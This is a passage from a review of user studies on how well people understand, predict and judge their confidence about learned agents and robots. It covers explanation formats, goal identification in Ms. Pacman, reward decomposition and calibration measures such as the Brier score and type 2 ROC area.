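### False statements in explanations

Language models can include false statements in an explanation, such as a claim about a victim who isn't there. Zhang, Guo and colleagues asked participants to mark anything incorrect and found no significant relationship between what they marked and the actual errors. The researchers concluded that people cannot reliably detect false statements.

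Actual errors in the explanations also had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's predictions. Errors that people thought they had spotted were associated with worse predictions in only one of four comparisons, the one with human-written explanations. A false detail may do little harm if readers can still infer the agent's next action from the explanation. For example, an explanation could be wrong about what is in a distant room but right that the agent is heading west.

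The odds ratio between actual and perceived errors was 1.62, but its standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 10. The study was therefore too small to show whether people are quite good at detecting errors or cannot detect them at all.

People predicted much better with the generated explanations than with the example-based ones, but they did not significantly prefer them. In interviews, some said that an example-based explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but that they liked it anyway, because it could have been true of a different agent.

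### The same policy in four formats

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) compared explanations that presented the same information in different ways. Comparisons between explanations usually change the information as well. The 231 participants, recruited online, watched videos of a simulated car on a three-lane motorway and answered four questions about what it would do next, first without an explanation and then with one.

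Each person saw an explanation that contained the car's whole policy in one of four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and better laid-out text, or a short program of if-else statements. For each question, they chose from five answers, such as "move right and speed up" or "none of the above."

After the researchers adjusted for participants' earlier answers, people with the tree answered about 1.3 more questions correctly than people with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people with the basic text. These differences are large for a four-question test. But people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, so a researcher who had asked only for opinions would have recommended the format with which people predicted worse.

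A tree may be easier to apply than text because a person can start at the top and ignore every branch that does not fit the situation. With text, people have to find the relevant conditions themselves. This tree was only three levels deep, so people reached an action after at most three yes-or-no questions. The advantage might not hold for a tree with hundreds of branches.

Compared with the tree or program, the simplified text worked relatively better for participants with less computer science experience than for those with more. But only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience, too few to account for the tree's overall lead on their own. One participant complained that the program made them "second guess" their first answer.

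Before the test, some participants saw a video in which the car reached a finish line, and others saw one in which it crashed. The same policy controlled the car in both videos. Those who saw the crash had a less favourable attitude to the car, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they used the explanation to make predictions.

People could look at the policy while they applied it, so their scores do not measure how well they would have remembered it later. The policy also came from a collection that people had specified for such cars. A policy that a neural network learned by trial and error might be much harder to write down in any of the four formats.

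### Familiar and unfamiliar behaviour

People start with expectations about what a sensible agent would do, as the tank decisions showed. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, found that these expectations may matter more than how complicated the robot's task is. They taught 24 people about three simulated robots. For each robot, people saw 25 examples of a state and the robot's action in it, then answered 20 questions about what the robot would do in a given state.

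People scored 75% on average. Many found the recycling robot intuitive, although its task had about 80,000 states. A number of people had the most trouble with a robot that moved around a room with five doors, although its task had only 400 states. It headed for the nearest odd-numbered door and sometimes drove backwards, which people did not expect.

All participants learned about the robots in the same order, with the recycling robot last, so practice may have made that robot seem easier. Practice cannot explain why they struggled more with the door robot than with the rescue robot, which they had learned about earlier. Still, the robots differed in many ways, and the study did not vary familiarity separately from those differences.

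Qian and Unhelkar mainly wanted to know who should choose the examples. For the recycling robot, people averaged 90% when they could mix examples chosen by an algorithm with examples they requested themselves, compared with 68% when the algorithm chose them all. But each average came from only eight people, and the selection method had no significant effect on action scores across the three robots (p = 0.17).

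### Why the percentages cannot be compared

We cannot tell which people understood their robots better by comparing the 75% from this study with the 80% that the feedback group in the paired study reached on its last action test. People had to do different things in the two tests and got different help.

| Study | Where the policy came from | What people predicted | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
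| Gu and colleagues | The person's own demonstrations | One step on a grid | Teaching the robot and, in one group, watching it |
| Anderson and colleagues | Trial-and-error learning | Which object a tank would attack | The current map and earlier decisions |
| Zhang, Guo and colleagues | Hand-written strategies | The next action of a medic or engineer | The agent's recent moves and an explanation of the current one |
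| Tambwekar and Gombolay | A decision tree that a person specified | A car's next few actions | A video and the whole policy |
| Qian and Unhelkar | Calculation from a reward function | A robot's action in a given state | 25 examples |

Correcting each score for guessing would remove only one of these differences. Scores also depend on how many actions people have to predict and how the researcher treats tied actions. The choice of situations may matter most. If Anderson and colleagues had tested only the four easy decisions, most people would have seemed to understand the tank agent without any explanation. Testing only the two hardest would have made it seem that nobody understood the agent, whatever explanation they had seen.

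## How well do people identify what a learned agent is trying to achieve?

Someone who often mispredicts an agent's next action may still know what the agent is trying to achieve. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning), Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used the goal identification test that Gyevnar and Towers had proposed. They gave 100 people explanations of how agents played the video game Ms. Pacman and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. On average, people were right about 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody got more than nine of the 16 questions right.

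### Four goals and four explanations

In Ms. Pacman, the player moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating a power pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. Towers and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of four goals:

- Eat dots: 1 point for each dot.
- Eat power pills and ghosts: 1 point for each pill or blue ghost.
- Survive: half a point for every time step alive.
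- Lose a life: minus half a point for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

A human player might have any of the first three goals. The researchers included the fourth to test whether people could recognise behaviour that makes no sense from a human point of view, as someone debugging an agent may need to do.

Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. The researchers took 20 moments from the agents' games and explained what each of the four agents would do at that moment. Every combination of moment and agent appeared equally often, so a person who looked only at the picture would average 25%, whichever goals they tended to guess.

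| Explanation | What participants received | Correct answers | People with at least three of four right |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Similar past situation | A video of the agent playing from a similar moment during its training | 53.0% | 44 |
| Expected future rewards | A description and chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action | A sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% | 8 |
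| Saliency map | A picture highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 5 |
| Guessing | | 25.0% | About 5 |

The two explanations of the agent's future did better than the two that covered only its next action. A single action can serve several goals. An agent that moves left may be going for a dot or fleeing a ghost, so one action barely changes the probability of each goal in the Bayesian calculation described earlier. A saliency map can be even less informative. It can show that a ghost influenced the agent's choice, but not whether the agent was trying to eat it, avoid it or be caught by it.

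The most successful explanation was a video, which shows a series of actions and some of their consequences. If the agent eats a power pill and then chases the ghosts, the viewer has good evidence of its goal. The video was therefore close to watching the agent play, much like the explanatory trajectories in the paired study. No other explanation was a video, so the experiment cannot show how much of the advantage came from the information and how much from the format.

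When the explanation was the agent's next action, people who identified the goal correctly took longer to answer than people who were wrong (p = 0.029). Towers and colleagues suggest that those who were right used the time to imagine how the action could help achieve each goal. Answering time was not significantly related to accuracy for the other three explanations, so this result could be due to chance.

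### Which goals people confused

The chart of expected rewards worked mainly for one goal. People identified the life-losing agent 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% for the other three. The life-losing agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign without understanding how it played, yet about half still answered incorrectly.

In principle, the chart could also distinguish the other three agents. The expected reward should be a steady half point per time step for the agent rewarded for surviving, and an occasional whole point for the agent rewarded for eating pills and ghosts. But people had to connect these patterns to a reward function, and few seem to have done so.

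With the videos, people did best on the agent that ate power pills and ghosts (69.3%) and worst on the one that ate dots (40.5%). More people thought the dot-eating agent was after pills and ghosts (46 answers) than identified it correctly (41). The two strategies overlap because an agent on its way to a power pill eats the dots in its path, and an agent clearing the maze of dots comes across power pills.

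People identified the life-losing agent's goal correctly 45 times, but 28 times they said it was after pills and ghosts, and 21 times they said it was trying to survive. An agent that runs towards a ghost in order to die may look much like one that hunts ghosts. The survival answers are harder to explain, but an agent may seem to be trying to survive if it does not die in a short video.

When people knew only the next action, they identified the agent that was trying to survive 46.5% of the time. This should be compared with about 33% rather than with random guessing, because people chose "survive" about a third of the time even when the agent had a different goal. Across all agents, they gave this answer 144 times out of 400, compared with 111 for eating dots, 86 for losing a life and 59 for eating pills and ghosts.

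Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than die. If so, people debugging agents would tend to miss the ones that most needed fixing. But this preference cannot be the whole explanation, since people chose "lose a life" more often than "eat power pills and ghosts", which is a sensible goal.

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. Towers and colleagues take this as a sign that people and neural networks disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a given goal. They may be right, but random guessing would also produce this result about a third of the time. The clearest sign of a shared mistake is that participants answered 37 times that the life-losing agent was eating dots, well above the 25 expected from guessing.

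### How far to trust the low scores

Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants in their survey were confused by the explanations or unsure what to do. They also tested comprehension at the start but did not check attention later. Both problems would push scores towards 25%, so clearer instructions might have improved the scores. Still, the same people got more than half the questions right with videos, so most must have understood the basic task.

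Four questions per explanation are too few to tell much about any one person, but each overall percentage comes from about 400 answers and has a standard error of roughly two to three percentage points. The result for expected rewards is therefore clearly above the 25% expected from guessing, while the results for next actions and saliency maps could easily be due to chance.

The agents also sometimes took actions that looked poor to a person who knew their goal. Towers and colleagues suggest training future agents for up to 20 times as long. Better agents' goals would probably be easier to identify, but people who debug agents usually work with imperfect ones, so a test that used only expert agents would be less realistic.

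The participants were often confident in their wrong answers, so they would have had little reason to look for more evidence.

### Working out which rewards matter most

An agent may pursue several rewards at once, and a person may need to know which it prioritises. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to compare an agent's rewards two at a time. A simulated car, for example, could earn rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-most lane. For each pair, participants said which reward the car prioritised or whether it was indifferent, so random guessing would be correct 33% of the time. After screening, 127 participants remained in the car test and 159 in a similar test with Pacman agents.

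Some people watched short videos of the agent, and others saw still pictures with reward bars like those in the tank game. For both formats, the researchers chose either random situations from the agent's runs or moments when its choice of action mattered most.

The reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both games. Choosing important moments for the videos significantly helped people who watched Pacman, but not those who watched the car. The differences were large for a car called Fast and Furious, which earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes.

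| What people saw | Success rate for Fast and Furious |
|---|---:|
| Reward bars, important moments | 55% |
| Reward bars, random moments | 44% |
| Videos, important moments | 26% |
| Videos, random moments | 18% |

Both video groups did worse than guessing. A fast car has to change lanes to overtake, so people may have mistaken changing lanes, a means of going faster, for the car's main priority.

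In the Ms. Pacman survey, by contrast, videos worked much better than charts of expected rewards. But those charts showed only the size and timing of the rewards, so people had to work out what the rewards were for. Septon and colleagues' bars had labels such as "change lane", so people could often read the answer from them. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars may have been too well suited to their task. Their results show that people can use labelled bars to compare an agent's priorities, but are weaker evidence of whether people could recognise those priorities in its behaviour.

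The Pacman agents also show that reading the reward function may not be enough to know an agent's priorities. One agent received 1 point for a normal pill (a dot), 5 for a power pill and between 20 and 160 for a blue ghost. It nevertheless focused on normal pills because the maze contained so many of them. Someone who had read only the list of points would probably have given the wrong answer. The researchers determined the correct answers by watching the agents play and examining the agents' expected rewards.

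### Picking the object that matters to an agent

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, also tested whether people could identify what Pacman agents prioritised. They trained one agent with the game's usual scoring, one that gained points only from power pills, and one that gained points for each time step in which no ghost killed it. They report that the first agent focused on blue ghosts, although its scoring gave pills and ghosts the same relative values as the scoring for the agent that focused on normal pills. Those two agents' training differed in other ways, including a penalty for dying, so knowing what earns an agent points may not be enough to predict its strategy.

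Participants saw five game situations for each agent, along with the action it took. They then chose up to two objects from a list of six as the most important to the agent's strategy. They got a point if they chose the right object and no wrong one. Choosing Pacman as well did not count against them, because every agent relied on knowing Pacman's position.

Some participants also saw *counterfactual* images, altered versions of each situation that were meant to make the agent act differently. For example, if Pacman avoids the shortest path to a pill but takes it when the ghost is removed, it was probably avoiding the ghost. The table compares participants who saw no counterfactual images, those who saw images from an older method, and those who saw images from the researchers' new method.

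| Group | Participants | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No counterfactual images | 30 | 0.80 |
| Older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| New method | 23 | 1.65 |

Choosing at random among all possible selections of one or two objects would score about 0.3 on average, so even people without counterfactual images learned something from the agents' actions. People who saw the new images scored significantly higher than those who saw no images (p = 0.001) or the older ones (p = 0.038), but they still missed almost half the points. In a separate check on the three Pacman agents, the new images changed the agent's action as intended only 46% to 59% of the time, so images that did this more reliably might help people more.

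The exclusion rules may have exaggerated the benefit. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group and excluded some, including those who never looked at the counterfactual images. This rule could remove inattentive people only from the groups that had such images. They excluded seven people from the group with the new images and none from the group that had no counterfactual images.

Huber and colleagues then asked people to choose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. (Towers and colleagues attribute a similar test to Septon and colleagues, but participants in that study compared rewards within a single agent.) The images made no significant difference to these choices. A person can know that an agent hunts blue ghosts without knowing whether that is a good way to win. An aggressive agent can earn enough points from blue ghosts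 to outscore one that survives longer, though people often assume that the agent that lives longest will score most.

### Inferring an objective from chosen examples

It would help passengers in a self-driving car to know how it balances speed against keeping its distance from other cars, though they don't need to describe its reward function. Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, points out that watching a car on a mostly empty road reveals little about this balance, because cars with different driving styles behave alike there. Passengers might need hours or days to learn what to expect, unless someone chose more informative examples.

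*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which an algorithm chose such examples. The algorithm considers many possible sets of reward weights and assumes that a person rules out those that don't fit what the car does. It then picks the driving situations that would leave the person most confident in the correct set.

A perfect observer would need only one example, because each incorrect set of weights would have produced at least a slightly different path. People cannot see such small differences, so the researchers tried several more forgiving assumptions. One was that a person rules out a set of weights only if it would have produced a clearly different path.

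Of 191 people recruited online, 161 passed an attention check and were kept. Participants watched the examples, then saw six new situations with four possible paths in each. They picked the path that best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each situation was the confidence rating, counted as negative if the answer was wrong.

This test measures whether people can use what they have inferred about the objective without having to put it into words. It doesn't prove that they inferred an objective, because they could have picked a path that resembled one they had already seen.

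Examples chosen for people who miss small differences led to significantly better scores than the single example chosen for a perfect observer (p = 0.025), but not significantly better scores than eight randomly chosen situations tested with another 28 people (p = 0.23).

Huang and colleagues found that people often generalised too far. People who saw the car merge in front of another car but never behind one tended to think it would always merge in front. They were worse at predicting when it would merge behind than people who had seen no merging. When the researchers added examples of each type of manoeuvre, people scored higher than with random situations, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers note that they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

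The dependence on good coverage may also explain why the Ms. Pacman videos were not more effective. A video of an agent chasing a ghost could lead people to think it always chases ghosts, when at other times it would have gone for the dots.

### Judging what a robot has learned from its questions

Someone teaching a robot already knows the goal and wants to find out whether the robot has learned it. Some robots learn by showing their teacher two possible movements and asking which is better. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) tested whether people could use such a robot's questions to judge what it had learned.

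In the first study, a robot arm was learning how high to move, how far to stay from a ball and whether to finish above a bowl. If both movements in a question end above the bowl but at different heights, a person can infer that the robot has learned about the bowl but is still uncertain about the height. The algorithm chose the two movements in each question so that their average features matched what the robot had learned and their differences matched its uncertainty.

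Fifty people watched a robot ask sets of three questions and rated its knowledge of each preference from 1 to 5. They rated its knowledge significantly lower for preferences it was unsure about, whether there was one or two of these (p < 0.001). A follow-up with another 50 people found no significant difference between questions that covered all the robot's uncertainties at once and questions that covered one at a time. These results are average ratings, so they do not show how many people judged the robot correctly. The robot also chose its questions to make its knowledge clear, unlike most robots that learn this way.

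Two in-person studies, with ten people each, compared two kinds of question. One kind was chosen only to help the robot learn people's preferences, while the other also revealed what it had learned. The first study found no significant difference in how well the robot's final behaviour matched those preferences. In one task of the second study, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People who answered the more revealing questions noticed this and recognised that the robot had learned the other two preferences. With the other kind, people were unsure about all three preferences.

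In another task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready to work by itself. The robot had typically learned enough after two to four questions. People usually stopped after about six of the more revealing questions, but they answered all 12 of the other questions. Habibian and colleagues' results are some evidence that a robot's questions can help people decide when to stop teaching, although ten people is a very small sample.

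### Why the grid robot's teachers did so much better

Accuracy was 96% in the paired grid study by Gu and colleagues, but 53% with the best explanation in Ms. Pacman. Guessing does not explain the gap, because the results corrected for guessing are 92% and 37%.

The bigger difference is that the grid robot's teachers predicted where it would stop, whereas the Ms. Pacman participants had to identify the reward behind an agent's behaviour. If Towers and colleagues had asked whether each agent would eventually lose a life, nearly everyone could have answered correctly without knowing the agent's goal.

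The teachers also knew their robots much better. They had to give at least four sets of demonstrations, so people in the feedback group would have watched about 20 runs of their own robots before the last test. All five destination questions in that test were about the same robot. The teachers had also chosen the demonstrations themselves, and only the robot moved on the grid. In the Ms. Pacman survey, people had one explanation for each question, the agent could change from one question to the next, and the ghosts could change what a sensible agent would do.

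The teachers might have done much worse if they had been asked what their robots had learned. For example, the teacher of a robot that always goes to the preferred goal could correctly predict its destination from every cell within the move budget and still wrongly believe that it had learned to take the budget into account.

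## What do certainty ratings add?

A teacher who wrongly expects the robot to respect the move budget may be sure, or may suspect that the robot has learned something simpler. The prediction is wrong in both cases, but a teacher with doubts is more likely to check before leaving the robot unsupervised.

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) divides answers into four kinds, according to whether the person was right and whether they were confident. The table shows the four kinds for someone who predicts that a robot vacuum cleaner will turn away from the stairs.

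| | Sure | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Leaves the robot to work, and it turns away | Watches or stops it unnecessarily |
| Wrong | Leaves the robot to work, and it falls | Watches it and may stop it in time |

Suppose that stopping the robot takes one minute, recovering from a fall takes 20 minutes, and stopping always prevents a fall. Stopping then saves time on average if the chance of a fall is above 5%. In situations where the robot falls 20% of the time, a person who knows this will stop it and lose one minute. A person who is 99% sure that it will turn away will let it carry on and lose an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes. Both people expect the robot to turn away, so their predictions are equally accurate, but the second person loses three more minutes on average only because they are too certain.

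Being wrongly sure that a robot will fall does much less harm than being wrongly sure that it won't, because the person wastes only a minute each time they stop it. Researchers who count confident errors should therefore also report what people were wrong about.

### What a low rating can mean

A person who rates their certainty in a prediction about the grid robot at 2 out of 7 may not know which goal it is heading for. Or they may know the goal but see two equally short routes to it, or they may rarely give any prediction more than a 4.

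When two actions are tied, low certainty can be correct. On the four-by-four grid described earlier, a person who knows only that the robot takes a shortest route gets 70% of its moves right on average. Their average certainty should also be 70%, because they can be sure in six cells but only 50% sure in the nine with ties. A researcher who took the nine low ratings as poor understanding would be penalising this person for judging their own knowledge accurately. Someone with the same knowledge who claimed to be sure in every cell would seem to understand the robot better, but would be overconfident in nine of them.

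Gu and colleagues give ties as one reason why certainty about actions stayed flat in the paired study. Ties limit how certain people should become, but they don't explain why the no-feedback group's certainty didn't rise as its action score doubled. That group may have started out overconfident, in which case the same ratings would have been better justified at the end.

Asking about the destination from the same cell would help separate these kinds of doubt. A person who is sure of the destination but unsure of the first move probably sees more than one route, while someone unsure of both probably has doubts about the policy. The researcher could also ask whether any other move seems just as likely, and check whether people name the tied one.

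Another problem is that people use rating scales differently. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who rates every answer low out of shyness or humility, but can still tell their good answers from their bad ones. They call a general tendency towards high or low ratings *metacognitive bias*, and the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones *metacognitive sensitivity*. A single rating of overall understanding can't separate the two, because a modest person and a confused one might both give 3 out of 7 to "I understand what the robot learnt". With a rating for every prediction, a researcher can check whether the higher ratings go to the right answers.

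### Ratings, probabilities and a worked example

People are well *calibrated* if they are right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure, and likewise at other levels. Researchers can check this only if people state probabilities. As Fleming and Lau point out, a confidence rating of 4 means little outside the experiment in which someone gave it. A rating of 5 on a seven-point scale can't be treated as 71%, because nobody told the participants that it meant 71%. *The development of metacognitive ability in adolescence* similarly warns that its own confidence scale was relative and so could not show whether people were overconfident.

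Suppose a person makes ten predictions about where a robot will end up. For each one, they rate their certainty from 1 to 7 and state the chance that they are right.

| Rating | Stated chance of being right | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The average stated chance is 70%, but only 50% of the predictions are right, so this person is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

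The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of the stated chances. It is the average of

(f − c)²

where f is the stated chance and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Each of the four right answers at 90% adds 0.01 to the total, and the wrong one adds 0.81. The five answers at 50% add 0.25 each, whether they are right or wrong. The total is 2.10, which gives a Brier score of 0.21.

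The score has three components:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

- Outcome variance depends only on how often the person is right. Here it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated chance and the proportion of right answers. The person was right 80% of the time when they said 90%, and 20% of the time when they said 50%, so the error is (0.1² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.05.
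- Resolution measures how well the stated chances separate answers that are likely to be right from the rest. The proportions of 80% and 20% each differ from the overall 50% by 30 points, so the resolution is 0.3² = 0.09.

These give 0.25 + 0.05 − 0.09 = 0.21, as before.

Suppose another person gives the same ten answers but says 50% every time. Their calibration is perfect, but their resolution is zero and their Brier score is 0.25, which is worse than the overconfident person's. The overconfident person could find four of their five mistakes by checking only the five predictions they doubted, while the second person couldn't use their ratings to choose which predictions to check.

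Researchers who have only the 1 to 7 ratings can still measure whether right answers tend to get higher ones. Pairing each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones makes 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 16 pairs, the wrong answer has it in one, and the ratings are equal in eight. The *Goodman–Kruskal gamma* leaves out the equal ratings:

gamma = (16 − 1) / (16 + 1) ≈ 0.88

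It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The other common measure is the area under the *type 2 receiver operating characteristic curve*. To draw the curve, a researcher treats each rating in turn as the boundary between sure and unsure, and plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong ones. The area is also the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with equal ratings counting as half:

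area = (16 + 8/2) / 25 = 0.80

An area of 0.5 means the ratings do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and an area of 1 means they distinguish them perfectly. If this person had used 5 and 2 instead of 6 and 3, neither measure would have changed.

Gamma can be very misleading when people give the same rating to most answers. Suppose the person had rated one of their five mistakes at 1 and the other nine predictions at 7. Gamma would be 1, its maximum, even though four of the five mistakes had the highest possible rating. The area would be 0.60. Fleming and Lau prefer the area to gamma because, in theory, it does not depend on how readily someone gives high ratings. In practice, a person who gives the same rating every time will get an area of 0.5, whatever doubts they have.

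The area also tends to be larger when the task is easier, so it is a risky way to compare groups that differ in accuracy, as the two in the paired study did. Fleming and Lau recommend a measure called meta-d′, which compares people's ratings with those of someone who made the best possible use of the same evidence. But meta-d′ relies on a statistical model of simple perceptual choices, which may not suit a question with three possible destinations.

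Short tests cause further problems. On the last destination test in the paired study, most of the people who had watched their robots made no mistakes, so their ratings for right and wrong answers could not be compared. Even with ten predictions, if the person in the example had assigned their five high ratings at random, at least four would have gone to the five right answers about 10% of the time.

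The wording of the rating can matter too. *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* found a gamma of 0.68 when people rated their "confidence" and 0.44 when they rated "likelihood". The paper suggests that reading the word "confident" may strengthen the effect of people's confidence on their performance, so asking for a rating may change what the researcher is trying to measure. Some robot studies asked about certainty, others about confidence or being sure, which is another reason not to compare their ratings directly.

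### Confidence about Ms. Pacman's goals

Towers and colleagues had people rate their confidence, from "very unconfident" to "very confident", each time they tried to identify an agent's goal. People were confident or very confident in 859 of the 1,600 answers, and about 38% of those answers were right. Accuracy was about 33% for answers rated neutral and 29% for those rated unconfident or very unconfident. Confidence was therefore very weakly related to accuracy overall, though this varied with the explanation.

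The table below uses the published counts for each explanation. The areas under the curve pool everyone's answers, so they also reflect differences in how people used the scale.

| Explanation | Answers given with confidence | Right when confident | Right otherwise | Area under the curve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Video of a similar past situation | 271 of 400 | 57% | 46% | 0.56 |
| Expected future rewards | 180 of 400 | 37% | 34% | 0.51 |
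| Next action | 220 of 400 | 28% | 30% | 0.47 |
| Saliency map | 188 of 400 | 24% | 22% | 0.53 |

Only the video result clearly differs from 0.5, by about two standard errors, and even that is low. In *The development of metacognitive ability in adolescence*, the areas for individual participants ranged from 0.60 to 0.80 on a visual task where they were right about 71% of the time. Ms. Pacman was harder, which would tend to lower the area. Even so, a person debugging these agents would have gained almost nothing by rechecking only the answers they were unsure of.

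When people knew only the next action and were very confident, they were right in ten of 48 answers (20.8%). Guessing would give about 12 correct answers, so the shortfall could easily be chance. Towers and colleagues describe accuracy as falling with each step up in confidence for this explanation, but it was between 28.6% and 29.7% at the three middle levels. The apparent decline depends on the 48 very confident answers and nine very unconfident ones. It is safer to conclude that confidence had no useful relationship with accuracy here.

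Towers and colleagues call their participants overconfident. Whether that's right depends on what participants meant by "confident", since the word doesn't specify a probability. With four possible goals, being right 57% of the time is more than twice as good as guessing, and someone might reasonably call that confident. The claim is much harder to dispute for next actions and saliency maps, where people's confident answers were hardly more accurate than guesses.

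People also rated how well each explanation helped them understand the agent's goal. On a five-point scale, the next-action statements averaged 3.50 and the videos 3.56, although people were right nearly twice as often with the videos. The charts of expected rewards had the lowest rating, 3.01, even though people who used them had the second-highest accuracy. A statement that the agent will move left is easy to understand, and people may have mistaken understanding the statement for understanding why the agent would move left. The charts were more technical, so people who used them may have been more aware of what they didn't know.

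### Five weeks with a patrolling robot

The Ms. Pacman participants spent about 15 minutes with the agents. Gebellí and colleagues studied how certainty changed over five weeks among 31 nurses and nursing assistants who worked with a robot in a rehabilitation unit that mainly treated elderly patients. The robot patrolled the rooms by itself and sent alerts to the staff's phones when it detected a person on the floor, a patient standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open. The person who was going to deal with an alert pressed "I handle it". During some alerts, staff could also press "explain me more". The robot entered rooms 7,656 times and travelled more than 78 kilometres during the study.

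Gebellí and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire before any contact with the robot, right after a hands-on tutorial, and every week after that. It had six questions with five possible answers each. Some questions called for a prediction, such as what the robot would do after a closed-door alert, and others were about mechanisms, such as how it detected a standing person. After each answer, participants rated "I am sure about this answer" from 1 to 7 and chose how they knew from a list that included "I guess it". The researchers rescaled both the certainty ratings and the accuracy scores to run from 0 to 1.

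The tutorial covered the answers to only two of the six questions. Nineteen people completed the questionnaire both before and after it.

| Features of the robot | Certainty before | Certainty after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Explained in the tutorial | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Not explained | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Certainty and accuracy both rose significantly for the features the tutorial explained. For the other features, certainty also rose significantly, but accuracy did not (p = 0.37) and stayed close to the 0.20 expected from guessing.

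A certainty of 0.41 is about 3.5 on the original seven-point scale, which is below the midpoint. People had become less doubtful about the unexplained features but did not claim to be sure of them. The 0.41 and the 0.30 measure different things, so the first being higher does not show that people were overconfident. Gebellí and colleagues warn against comparing the levels directly and compare the trends instead.

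The difference between the trends is good evidence that a tutorial can make people feel surer about things it didn't cover. They may still have learned a little about those things, because a test with 19 people and four questions could easily miss a small improvement. The result for the explained features is also narrower than it seems, because the two questions about them, as printed in the paper, are almost identical. Both ask what happens when someone presses "I handle it".

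Gebellí and colleagues then compared the answers with how long each person had been logged in to the robot's app. They counted a feature as learnable if the person could have discovered it in the tutorial, by working near the robot or from an explanation they had requested, and as unlearnable otherwise. Across 67 weekly questionnaires, certainty about unlearnable features rose with hours of use (correlation 0.30), while accuracy fell (−0.40). For learnable features, certainty was more strongly correlated with use (0.62), but accuracy had no significant relationship with use (0.10).

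It seems odd that accuracy fell as people used the robot, since they had no knowledge of it to lose. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that some of the robot's behaviour went against people's intuitions, and that nothing happened to correct those intuitions. A new user might choose among the five answers roughly at random and be right about 20% of the time, while an experienced user who had settled on a plausible but wrong answer would be right less often.

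The reasons people gave for their answers fit this account. "I guess it" was a common reason even for answers with middling certainty ratings, between 3 and 5. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that as people grow comfortable with a robot, they feel they understand it better in general, including the parts they have only imagined.

The correlations are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. The 67 questionnaires came from at most 31 people, so many were repeat responses from the same people in different weeks. The paper reports ordinary correlations, which treat every questionnaire as independent. Shifts and holidays also changed who took part each week, with an average of 15 people per round. Some of the apparent trend could therefore be a difference between people who used the app a lot and people who didn't, even if no one's accuracy fell.

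The definition of "unlearnable" could also have contributed. For example, once a person had requested an explanation of how the robot detected closed doors, that question no longer counted as unlearnable for them. The heavy users left in this part of the analysis had never asked, and they may have been less curious or less aware of the gaps in their knowledge.

A separate analysis compared people by time at work instead of time in the app. People who had worked near the robot for at least a month were more certain about unlearnable features than people in their first week (0.45 compared with 0.27) and slightly less accurate (0.17 compared with 0.20), but neither difference was significant.

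### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists had found something similar with much simpler machines. People tend to think they understand how things work better than they do, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

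People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them than before. They overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have found the same overestimation in experts and children as well as in adult novices.

One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that ordinary English encourages this. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. After the tutorial, the nursing staff knew how to respond to an alert, and they may have mistaken this for knowing how the robot detected a closed door.

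Making predictions may reduce the illusion of understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports an experiment in which people's sense of understanding consistently fell when they had to apply what they thought they understood. In the paired study, everyone rated their understanding of the robot after finishing both tests, which may have lowered the ratings in both groups. A researcher could collect ratings before and after the tests and report the change.

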